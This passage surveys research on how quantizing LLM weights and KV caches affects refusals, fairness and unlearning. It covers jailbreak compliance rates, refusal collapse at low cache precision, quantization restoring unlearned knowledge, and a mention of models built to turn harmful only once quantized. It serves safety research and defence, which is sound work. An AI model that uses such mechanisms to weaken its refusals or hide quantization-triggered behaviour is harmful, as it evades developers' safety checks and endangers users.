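A refusal usually depends on the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability to starting its reply to a harmful request with a refusal and 45% to starting with a helpful phrase, and rounding swaps these probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model now complies. In a 200-token text that contains this refusal, the loss rises by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 at one token, or 0.001 on average, so perplexity rises by only 0.1%. The text that developers use to measure perplexity, often from Wikipedia, may contain no harmful requests.

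Some safety benchmarks don't measure refusals. SafetyBench, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about what is safe or ethical. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, gave it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to an "abliterated" copy, with the internal directions that produce refusals removed. Both scored 73.9%, but linguists who judged the models' written answers to risky questions rated 90.6% of the original's answers safe and 58.7% of the altered copy's.

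Fairness can also change while average accuracy stays the same, because fairness depends on differences between groups. If a classifier is 80% accurate on comments about each of two equally common groups, and rounding changes its accuracy to 85% for one and 75% for the other, its average is still 80%.

The slope of the loss suggests a further reason. After training it is nearly zero, so small rounding errors $d$ raise the average loss mainly through the squared term. But the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) that a model complies with isn't at a minimum. If this share is $R$, its slope is $r$, and $c$ scales the errors up or down, then

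$$L(w+cd) \approx L(w) + \frac{c^2}{2}\, d^\top H d, \qquad R(w+cd) \approx R(w) + c\, r^\top d$$

Halving the errors would cut the rise in loss to a quarter, but the change in compliance only to a half.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreaks at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. When the quantization errors were halved, compliance was still 5.8 points below the original, more than half of the full drop, while the likelihood the model gave to harmless text hardly changed. Reversing the sign of every error raised compliance instead. Shuffled or random errors of the same size moved compliance by up to several points either way, but their average effect was close to zero. If the slope explains these results, a flatter loss surface would protect perplexity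 better than refusals, because flattening reduces only the squared term.

### What tests of quantized models have found

Kharinaev and colleagues quantized the weights of two models and asked them 1,067 risky questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic judge rated safe. The judge agreed with human raters 92% of the time.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
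|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama was safer with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QuIP#, so fewer bits did not always mean less safety. According to Kaya, the study now covers 66 quantized models and still finds no method consistently safest.

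*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much larger losses. It measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. The unquantized model complied with 0.3% of them. Three of the four quantization methods tested also train the model on example conversations, and the last column shows the effect of training on ten harmful examples instead of harmless ones.

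| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits, harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (PTQ, no fine-tuning) | 10.5% | 17.4% | 38.6% | – |
| AQLM (PTQ with fine-tuning) | 17.1% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 82.0% | 85.3% |

The paper also reports 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ, but in a harsher test that varies the decoding settings to find weaknesses. The unquantized model complied with 18% to 30% of requests in that test, so the 42.4% is not comparable to the 0.3%.

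These results do not show that QAT is worse for safety than PTQ, although later papers sometimes cite them that way. At 4 bits, LLM-QAT preserved safety slightly better than both PTQ methods, and Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT generally preserves more safety when its training data is harmless. The exception is QLoRA, which they class as QAT. QLoRA keeps the quantized weights fixed and trains small adapters on top, so it is closer to ordinary fine-tuning of a quantized model.

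Fine-tuning probably causes much of the damage in the table. LLM-QAT's rate was already 15.1% at 8 bits, where rounding errors are tiny, and rose by less than two points at 4 bits. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals in a full-precision model. The 8-bit AWQ result is harder to explain, because AWQ involves no fine-tuning and 8-bit rounding moved the rate of harmful answers by at most 1.3 points in Kaya's tests of three other models.

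Other studies found little harm or even a benefit. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. According to Kaya's summary of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), refusal rates changed by at most 3 points with Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, but by up to 57 points with AWQ, GPTQ and 2- or 3-bit formats. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) found that 8-bit quantization made image-recognition models' confidence more accurate in nearly 40% of runs, though it also made the models rely more on misleading features such as backgrounds.

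Kaya found that 4-bit rounding reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance but made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful answer when given its first eight tokens. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an automatic judge, and by more according to human labels. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. Llama's extra refusals were not a clear improvement, because it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

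### Do the data and the language explain the disagreement?

The largest safety losses come from the training data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, including ten harmful examples in the training data raised LLM-QAT's rate by 54 points at 4 bits, while going from 8 to 4 bits raised it by less than two points. Developers who fine-tune while quantizing therefore have to check the data as carefully as the format.

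The language of the request explains some of the remaining variation. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested models on the same harmful requests in three languages. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model and language | Original | FP8 | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 |
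| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 14.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 30.4 | 15.3 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 79.2 | 72.3 | 77.6 |

GPTQ lowered Qwen's scores by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic but not in English, so an English-only test would have missed the loss. Some of the drop may come from nonsensical answers rather than harmful ones, because the researchers counted nonsensical answers separately from safe ones.

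In their fairness tests, quantization mostly caused small changes, some for the better and some for the worse. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers stereotyped sentences and where 50% is ideal, Llama scored 65.1% before quantization, 64.3% with AWQ and 66.1% with GPTQ. On a toxicity classification test, Gemma-7B's score dropped the most, from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ. Random guessing scores 0.5, so Gemma was no better than chance even before quantization.

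Data and language still leave much of the disagreement unexplained. Kaya used the same prompts, language and conversion software for all the main builds of a model, and the format still mattered. Q4_K_M did not significantly change Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did change Qwen. MXFP4 raised the loss on harmless text more than any other format in the analysis, yet it left Qwen's rate of harmful answers almost unchanged and lowered Llama's compliance by 16 points. The outcome seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, so results for one quantized copy are weak evidence about another.

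Auditors using small samples can also mistake random variation for damage. In Kaya's tests with supplied openings, 8-bit rounding changed the judge's verdict on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, but the changes occurred in both directions and mostly cancelled out. An auditor therefore has to compare overall rates, ideally with an 8-bit copy as a control, instead of counting the answers that changed.

### Quantizing the KV cache

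Quantizing the KV cache can make a model comply with prompts it would otherwise refuse, even if its weights stay at 16 bits. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. For each bit width, they measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

The bit width at which refusals collapsed ranged from 6 bits for Qwen-2.5-7B to 2 bits for Gemma-2-9B, which lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2. Mistral-7B began to fail at 4 bits. It is the clearest case of a hidden failure, since it lost 15.2% of its refusals at that width while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so anyone measuring it would have noticed the failure. Some of Qwen's lost refusals may have been broken text rather than useful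 help with a harmful request.

An 8-bit cache isn't always safe either. With an E5M2 cache in vLLM, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals. It lost 7.1% with the more precise E4M3 and only 0.2% with a simulated uniform 8-bit grid.

Xu and colleagues explain the differences by where a model stores the information behind its refusals. Earlier research found that refusals depend on a few directions in a model's activations. Perplexity reflects errors in all directions, so damage to these few can go unnoticed. The damage also depends on outlier channels, which increase the step size when channels share a scale. Suppose the largest channel in a layer has a range of 100 and a channel that matters for refusals has a range of 4. With one shared 4-bit scale, the step size is 100/15 ≈ 6.7. The smaller channel's whole range fits within one step, so most of its information is lost. With its own scale, that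 channel would have a step size of 4/15 ≈ 0.27.

If $R_c$ is the range of channel $c$, $R$ is the largest range, and $S$ is the set of channels that matter for safety, then giving each channel its own scale reduces the squared error in $S$ by the fraction

$$1 - \frac{\tfrac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} R_c^2}{R^2}$$

In the example, this is 1 − 0.04² = 99.8%. If the safety channel were itself an outlier with a range of 95, separate scales would remove only 10% of its error.

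Xu and colleagues use this as a diagnostic. They quantize one layer's cache at a time to find the layer where the most refusals disappear, then measure how many come back when each channel in that layer has its own scale. If most come back, they recommend a separate scale for every 64 channels. Otherwise, they keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The procedure takes about 35 GPU-minutes and requires no training.

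| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost | Remedy | Refusals lost with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Groups of 64 | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% | Groups of 64 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | Groups of 64 | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% | Groups of 64 | 5.4% |
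| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Groups of 64 | 7.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.2% | Groups of 64 | 4.2% |

The remedies increased the cache's memory use by 3% to 7%, except in Phi-3.5-mini, where they increased it by 47%. The ninth model in this test, LLaMA-3.1-8B, lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 4 bits and needed no remedy.

The remedies worked, but the evidence for why they worked is weaker. None of the eleven models fell into the lowest band of the diagnostic, where safety and outlier channels are supposed to coincide. Qwen and Yi-1.5-9B received different remedies despite having similar values (54.5% and 50.0%). A developer should therefore try both remedies and measure refusals after each. Preventing outliers during pretraining might help some models for the same reason that separate scales do, but its effect on refusals would need testing.

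### Methods that protect refusals

The methods below optimise different things. Q-resafe trains the quantized model on pairs of answers. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective that PTQ minimises. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to repair a model that fine-tuning has made unsafe. Al Hakim and colleagues keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits. The table gives one main result for each method. Lower is better for harmful answers, and higher is better for SafetyBench.

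| Method | Model and format | Safety measure | Original | Ordinary quantization | With the method | Capability without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit weights | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 42.2% | 1.8% | 6.4 → 7.1 (MT-Bench) |
| Contrastive loss | Llama-3.1-8B, W4A4 | SafetyBench | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 65.3% → 65.5% (11 tests) |
| Q-realign | Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmful fine-tuning, W8A8 | Harmful answers | 40.4% | – | 7.9% | 48.0% → 47.2% (MMLU) |
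| Critical-weight protection | Llama-3.1-8B, 40% of weights at 4 bits | Harmful answers | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | Similar (AlpacaEval) |

**Preference-based repair.** For each prompt, Q-resafe generates one answer with the original model, $y_w$, and one with the quantized model, $y_l$. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on preferred and rejected answers, with the original's answer as the preferred one. If $\pi_0$ is the quantized model before repair, $\pi$ the model during repair, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

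$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the original model's answer becomes more likely and the quantized model's earlier answer becomes less likely. No one has to label the answers. By default, Q-resafe updates only the 60% of weights with the largest product of value and gradient.

The training objective matters more than which weights are trained. Starting from a 4-bit LLM-QAT model, ordinary DPO on all weights reduced harmful answers to 1.5% and Q-resafe reduced them to 1.6%, whereas training on labels left 12.4%. Q-resafe was faster than ordinary DPO, taking 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 9.6.

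**A contrastive loss during PTQ.** Wee and colleagues start from a PTQ method that learns rotations and scales to make rounding less harmful. They train these to keep the quantized model, $p_Q$, close to the safety-trained model, $p_{FT}$, and away from the pretrained model that existed before safety training, $p_{PT}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{FT}\,\|\,p_Q) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{PT}\,\|\,p_Q)$$

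The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. The method needs only ordinary calibration text and took 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 minutes for the PTQ method it builds on.

With $\alpha = 1$ and all tokens included, this loss can push the quantized model past the safety-trained one, although Wee and colleagues argue that it is lowest when the two match exactly. In a two-token example, suppose the pretrained model refuses with probability 0.3 and the safety-trained one with 0.8. If the quantized model refuses with probability $q$, the loss is a constant plus $0.5\ln(1-q) - 0.5\ln q$, which keeps falling as $q$ rises past 0.8 towards 1. This overshooting may be why perplexity rose to 69,031 at $\alpha = 1$ in the version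 without token selection. Perplexity was even higher, at 210,176, in the version that selected tokens by probability alone. The final version stayed stable, with a perplexity of 8.43, which Wee and colleagues credit to selecting the tokens on which the two reference models differ most.

The benefit is modest. SafetyBench accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with the best other PTQ method for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 points higher for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 points higher for Qwen2-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, Wee and colleagues reported the settings that scored best on SafetyBench itself, and neighbouring settings scored about one to two points lower. SafetyBench also failed to detect the missing refusals in the abliterated Llama. The researchers do report better resistance to harmful requests for Qwen2-7B, which is more direct evidence.

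**Repair through quantization.** Q-realign is meant to repair safety damage caused by fine-tuning, not by rounding. It first trains a linear classifier to separate the original safe model's activations for harmless and harmful prompts in each layer. It then adjusts the quantizer's scales and clipping limits to keep each layer's output close to the fine-tuned model's on harmless prompts. The same adjustment is designed to move the activations for harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model tended to refuse.

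The method worked on several models. With harmful examples making up 10% of the fine-tuning data, the share of harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma2-9B, with a 2.3-point drop in accuracy, and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, with a 1.5-point drop. Tan and colleagues used 8-bit weights and activations, so these results don't show whether the method would withstand 4-bit rounding. Someone can also deliberately make a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized.

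**Keeping critical weights.** Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how strongly it affects a safety loss and a fairness loss, measured by squared gradients, and subtract its effect on general text. They keep the highest-scoring 60% at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. This averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so the model needs 70% of the original's memory, compared with 25% if every weight were stored at 4 bits. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits would lower the average to 6.4 bits. At that setting, Llama still gave harmful answers less often than the original, but SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

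Keeping some weights at their original precision should at best restore the original model's behaviour, so it doesn't explain why the mixed-precision Llama gave safe answers more often than the original. In Korean, the rate was 15.2% for the original and 66.1% for the mixed-precision model, and in Arabic it was 31.9% and 89.1%. The mixed-precision model may refuse more requests of all kinds in those languages, which a test with harmless Korean and Arabic requests could show.

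### Simulated rounding during safety training

All of these methods start from a model that has already learned to refuse. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could build safety into QAT itself, but they left this for future work, and little has appeared since. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) comes close by training models for safety with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its value at slightly shifted weights. This is meant to make refusals withstand general disturbances, including quantization, and is closer to noise training than to simulating a particular quantizer. Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes another repair after quantization, which projects the changed weights back into a space associated with safe behaviour.

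The best evidence that training can protect refusals from numerical errors comes from research on analog chips. Büchel and colleagues found that training with noise and distillation preserved nearly all of Phi-3-mini's refusals under simulated hardware noise. Distillation should also help with digital formats, because the quantized model learns to match the original's probabilities, including those for refusals. But the training text would have to include harmful requests, because otherwise the loss would hardly measure the tokens that refusals depend on.

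Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training (QAT) in Kimi K2 Thinking's post-training, the stage when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so its safety training may already include simulated rounding. Testing whether this helps would require comparing the model's refusal rates with those of a copy that Moonshot trained without QAT and quantized afterwards.

### Knowledge that returns after quantization

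*Unlearning* is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as private data or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that quantization can undo it. According to Wee and colleagues, quantization restored up to 83% of the removed information.

According to the paper, this happens because unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible, to preserve the model's other abilities. For example, a weight of 0.31 on a 4-bit grid with a step size of 0.129 rounds to code 2. If unlearning lowers the weight to 0.305, it still rounds to code 2, so the quantized weight is the same as if unlearning had never happened. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 0.005 has a 0.005/0.129 ≈ 4% chance of changing the code. On an 8-bit grid covering the same range, the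 step size is 0.0071 and the chance is about 70%.

This explanation is probably incomplete. As in QAT, each of the few weights that change code moves a full step, so the average movement stays about the same. A few large jumps evidently have a different effect from many small, coordinated changes, but the share of unchanged codes alone doesn't explain why.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes making fewer but larger changes. Its method, SURE, uses gradients to find the parts of the network that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. It updates only those parts, to protect the model's other abilities, and uses a high learning rate. In the example, a change of 0.1 would have a 78% chance of changing the code.

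*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) similarly edits only selected layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, more of its edits survived 4-bit rounding than when unlearning spread small changes over the whole model. The paper counts an edit as surviving if it is at least half a quantization step. This measure is rough, because an edit of exactly half a step changes the rounded value only half the time. A surviving edit also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, so a developer would still have to test the quantized model for it.

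QAT is a more direct solution when the format is known. If the software simulated rounding during unlearning, the loss would measure the knowledge that remains after rounding, and the latent weights would accumulate small updates until enough of the quantized weights changed. The result would hold only for that format, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to check every format that users are likely to choose.

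## Can deployment arithmetic be anticipated during training?

The more a developer knows in advance about the deployment arithmetic, the better they can prepare a model for it. Simulating one quantizer during training works if everyone who serves the model uses that quantizer. But providers often convert an open-weight model to a format that suits their own chips. They also sometimes run it with faulty software or the wrong settings, which training can't correct.

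### Three training objectives

If the developer knows the quantizer $Q$, they can minimise the loss of the rounded model, as QAT does:

$$\min_w\; L(Q(w))$$

If they know only that providers will use one of $n$ quantizers, they can minimise the average loss over all of them, perhaps giving more weight to the likelier ones:

$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Q_i(w))$$

If they know only that the errors will have a length of at most $r$, they can minimise the worst loss within that limit, which SAM does approximately:

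$$\min_w\; \max_{\|d\| \le r}\; L(w+d)$$

These objectives can lead to different models. Suppose a model has a single weight, and its loss has a narrow valley at 0.4 and a wide, slightly higher one at 1.1:

$$L(w) = \min\big(50\,(w-0.4)^2,\;\; 0.1 + 2\,(w-1.1)^2\big)$$

A grid with the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on contains the bottom of the narrow valley, which is at 0.4. On a grid shifted by 0.1, a weight of 0.4 rounds to 0.3 or 0.5, where the loss is 50 × 0.1² = 0.5.

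| Weight | Loss on the original grid | Loss on the shifted grid | Average | Worst loss for errors up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Training for the original grid alone would yield 0.4, which does badly if the provider uses the shifted grid. The other two objectives would yield 1.1, which has a loss of 0.12 instead of 0 if the provider uses the original grid.

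Whether averaging helps depends on how the quantizers differ. A finer grid with the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on also contains 0.4, so averaging over both grids would again choose 0.4. If the grid were instead equally likely to be shifted by any amount, the rounding error would spread evenly over one step, whatever the weight's value. The average loss would then equal the loss under evenly spread random noise, which is 0.17 at 0.4 and 0.11 at 1.1. Training with noise therefore suits a developer who can estimate the step size but not where the grid values will fall.

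The worst-case objective can be too conservative for a model with many weights. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one of a thousand directions and 1 in the others. The worst error lies entirely in the steep direction and raises the loss 91 times as much as an average random error of the same length. A developer might therefore give up accuracy to guard against an error that rounding almost never produces. Averaging has the opposite weakness, because the average can be good even when the model works badly in one format.

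### Training for several bit widths at once

So far, researchers have mainly applied the averaging objective to different bit widths. Matryoshka Quantization (Nair et al., 2025) trains one model for 8, 4 and 2 bits and takes the lower-bit codes from the leading bits of the 8-bit codes. For example, the 8-bit code 182 is 10110110 in binary. Its first four bits, 1011, equal 11 in decimal, which represents 11 × 16 = 176 on the 8-bit scale. Its first two bits, 10, equal 2, which represents 2 × 64 = 128. A provider can store the 8-bit model and produce the 4-bit and 2-bit models by dropping bits.

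Dropping bits always rounds down, which causes large errors at 2 bits. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Lossless Adaptive Bit Switching*, round to the nearest value instead. For example, dropping the last six bits of 182 gives 2, which represents 128, while rounding 182/64 (2.84) gives 3, which represents 192 and is much closer. They also found that the bit widths interfere with each other during joint training, especially at 2 bits. All widths share the same weights, but each has a different ideal step size, and the gradients for these step sizes differ greatly in magnitude. To reduce the interference, they lower the step sizes' learning rates at lower widths, multiplying them by 0.1 at 6 bits and 0.01 at 4 bits. They worked mainly with image classifiers.

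In *Bit-by-Bit*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) add the widths gradually. They train one block of a language model at a time, first for 8 bits, then for 8 and 4, and finally for 8, 4 and 2. The table shows Mistral-7B's perplexity and its average accuracy on five common-sense tests. The BF16 version had a perplexity of 8.24 and an accuracy of 74.0%. OmniQuant, a PTQ method, needed a separate run for each width.

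| Weight bits | OmniQuant | Matryoshka | *Bit-by-Bit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.24 / 73.8% | 8.43 / 73.5% | 8.33 / 73.5% |
| 4 | 8.47 / 73.6% | 8.63 / 73.1% | 8.79 / 72.2% |
| 2 | 50.99 / 59.7% | 13.05 / 66.0% | 10.73 / 65.4% |

At 8 and 4 bits, the joint models did slightly worse than the separate ones. (The paper's text gives 73.2% for *Bit-by-Bit* at 4 bits, which would make the gap smaller.) OmniQuant is a weak baseline at 2 bits, so the large gain there doesn't show that joint training beats single-width training. On Llama-2-7B at 2 bits, OmniQuant's perplexity was 11.06, compared with 7.39 for EfficientQAT and 6.50 for a *Bit-by-Bit* run with 2 bits as its only target.

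*WinQ* makes a fairer comparison with single-width QAT. The method's main purpose is to speed up QAT at very low precision, where training stalls near *saddle points*. At such a point the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and much of the surface is almost flat. Two or three times per run, WinQ moves each latent weight part of the way towards its rounded value:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\, Q(w)$$

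With $\alpha$ = 0.2, a latent weight of 0.31 that rounds to 0.4 would move to 0.328. The rounded model hardly changes, but the curvature around the latent weights increases, which helps training progress. WinQ also adds a small random number $u$ to each latent weight before rounding. The result differs only by $u$ from rounding the original weight on a grid shifted by $-u$, so the model trains on many slightly different grids. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 1-bit weights, perplexity was 15.3 with both techniques, 16.0 without the noise and 16.5 without moving the latent weights toward their rounded values. The noise must stay small, since quadrupling it raised perplexity to 18.5.

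In a preliminary experiment, the WinQ researchers used noise to train one model jointly for 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The table shows perplexity and average accuracy over eight tests. The single-width models used ParetoQ. The full-precision model had a perplexity of 9.6 and an accuracy of 58.5%.

| Weight bits | Single-width training | Matryoshka | Joint training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3 / 58.7% | 12.6 / 56.2% | 11.6 / 57.4% |
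| 3 | 10.9 / 57.2% | 13.8 / 54.6% | 11.9 / 57.1% |
| 2 | 12.5 / 56.7% | 20.2 / 50.5% | 13.3 / 55.4% |
| 1 | 16.9 / 51.9% | 44.0 / 46.5% | 20.7 / 47.4% |

Compared with single-width training, joint training raised perplexity by an average of 1.7, and by 3.8 at 1 bit. It reduced the amount of training by 75% because one run replaced four, but the step counts in the paper's table (640,000 for single-width training and 240,000 for joint training) don't match this saving. The 1.7 average uses ParetoQ as the baseline. Compared with WinQ's own single-width models, which were better, the average rise is 2.3.

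Joint training offers little at 4 bits, the width most relevant to current deployments. SpinQuant, which requires no QAT, had a perplexity of 10.3 on the same model, compared with 11.6 for the joint model, though SpinQuant's accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Including the 1-bit version may have made the others worse, given the competition that Huang and colleagues observed. Noise may not explain the joint model's whole advantage over Matryoshka, because the joint model also used a different quantizer for each width instead of sharing one set of codes.

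### Formats left out of training

Both experiments tested the joint models only at the bit widths used in training. A format left out of training is a better test of anticipation. In two such tests from earlier sections, Protsenko and colleagues' image networks improved at higher bit widths, and Büchel and colleagues' analog models tolerated 4-bit rounding. Both groups trained their models with random errors instead of one grid's rounding.

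Companies that convert released models are also testing them in formats not used in training, on a much larger scale. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking with INT4 expert weights, and NVIDIA (2025) released a copy in NVFP4 a month later. NVIDIA (2026) describes the same procedure for a later model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, in which the INT4 weights are expanded to BF16 and then quantized to NVFP4. The procedure also quantizes the experts' activations, which Moonshot's INT4 format leaves at 16 bits. vLLM's *nvfp4 example* is a published recipe for doing this to Kimi K2.6.

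The reason is cost. NVIDIA's newest chips have fast circuits for 4-bit floating-point (FP4) numbers, and INT4 models can't use them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B300 · Precision Comparison* gives the cost of serving these models on NVIDIA's B300 at 73 tokens per second per user as $0.70 per million tokens in FP4 and $2.28 in INT4.

The conversion loses some of what the model learned in INT4 training, because FP4 can't represent some of the distinctions between weights that the model had adapted to. FP4's values, unlike INT4's, are unevenly spaced, and its four largest magnitudes are 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the conversion maps a block's largest weight from INT4 code 7 to FP4's 6, then codes 3 and 4 become 2.57 and 3.43, which both round to 3. With the INT4 step of 0.129 from the first section, these two weights were 0.39 and 0.51 before the conversion, and both are 0.45 afterwards.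 Codes 6 and 7 also become the same value.

The table also includes Kimi K3, which Moonshot released with MXFP4 experts. NVIDIA (2026) converted these to NVFP4 and reduced part of the attention weights from BF16 to FP8, but its benchmark scores barely changed.

| Benchmark | K2.7-Code, INT4 | K2.7-Code, NVFP4 | K3, original | K3, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 47.4 | 48.2 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
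| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 88.3 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 69.5 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 71.9 | 72.5 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74.1 | 74.3 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | – | – | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | – | – | 75.0 | 75.1 |

The largest drop is 0.8 points and the largest gain is 3.1. The gain probably comes from random sampling, since coarser activations shouldn't make a model better. Differences of one or two points on a single benchmark therefore mean little. In NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026), even the unconverted K2.5 scored 47.7 on SciCode when NVIDIA ran it, a point below Moonshot's published score.

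These results suggest that a very large model can be converted from one 4-bit format to another without further training or much loss of accuracy. They don't show that INT4 training helped, because nobody has compared the converted models with copies that Moonshot trained in BF16 and NVIDIA then quantized. Large models lose little accuracy from 4-bit weights anyway, so INT4 training may have made little difference in either format. The results could be quite different for smaller models or formats with fewer bits.

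AMD changed the quantizer of Kimi K2.5 but kept the same number of bits per weight. Moonshot's version has one scale for every 32 weights, which the chip applies while converting each weight to BF16. AMD wanted to use its chip's integer multipliers, which are up to twice as fast. The integer multipliers add up integer products and can only apply a scale efficiently once the sum is complete, so all the weights in a sum need the same scale. AMD therefore expanded the weights and quantized them again with one scale per row of up to 7,168 weights. It also reduced the experts' activations to 8 bits.

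Sharing a scale among so many weights increases the rounding error even without outliers. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest of 32 is typically 2.3 times their standard deviation, and the largest of 7,168 is about 3.9 times. By the crest-factor formula in the first section, the error rises from about 0.9% of the signal's power to 2.6%. AMD reports 9% to 18% higher throughput and no loss of accuracy on GSM8K, with scores of 93.2% for the slower kernel and 93.6% for the faster one. Both kernels ran the newly quantized weights, so the test shows that the integer arithmetic did no harm, but not how the change of scales affected accuracy. Measuring that would require a comparison with Moonshot's original weights, which AMD didn't include.

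### Differences between providers

Users of an open-weight model can get noticeably different results from different providers. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares providers on *tool calls*, a model's structured requests for other software to do something, such as run a search. In November 2025, all of Kimi K2 Thinking's tool calls through Moonshot's own service and through Fireworks had the required format. The share was 99.0% at SiliconFlow, 95.7% at AtlasCloud and 87.1% at Parasail. Moonshot also tested two open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, for which the shares were 95.5% and 87.2%.

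It would be easy to blame these gaps on quantization, but the comparison doesn't separate it from other causes, and some of the known causes have nothing to do with arithmetic. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with an earlier Kimi K2 model. Moonshot's service had produced about 1,300 valid tool calls on the same test, while vLLM produced 218. An engineer traced the difference to three faults:

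- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM turned empty messages into a small data structure, and the text of that structure then appeared in the prompt.
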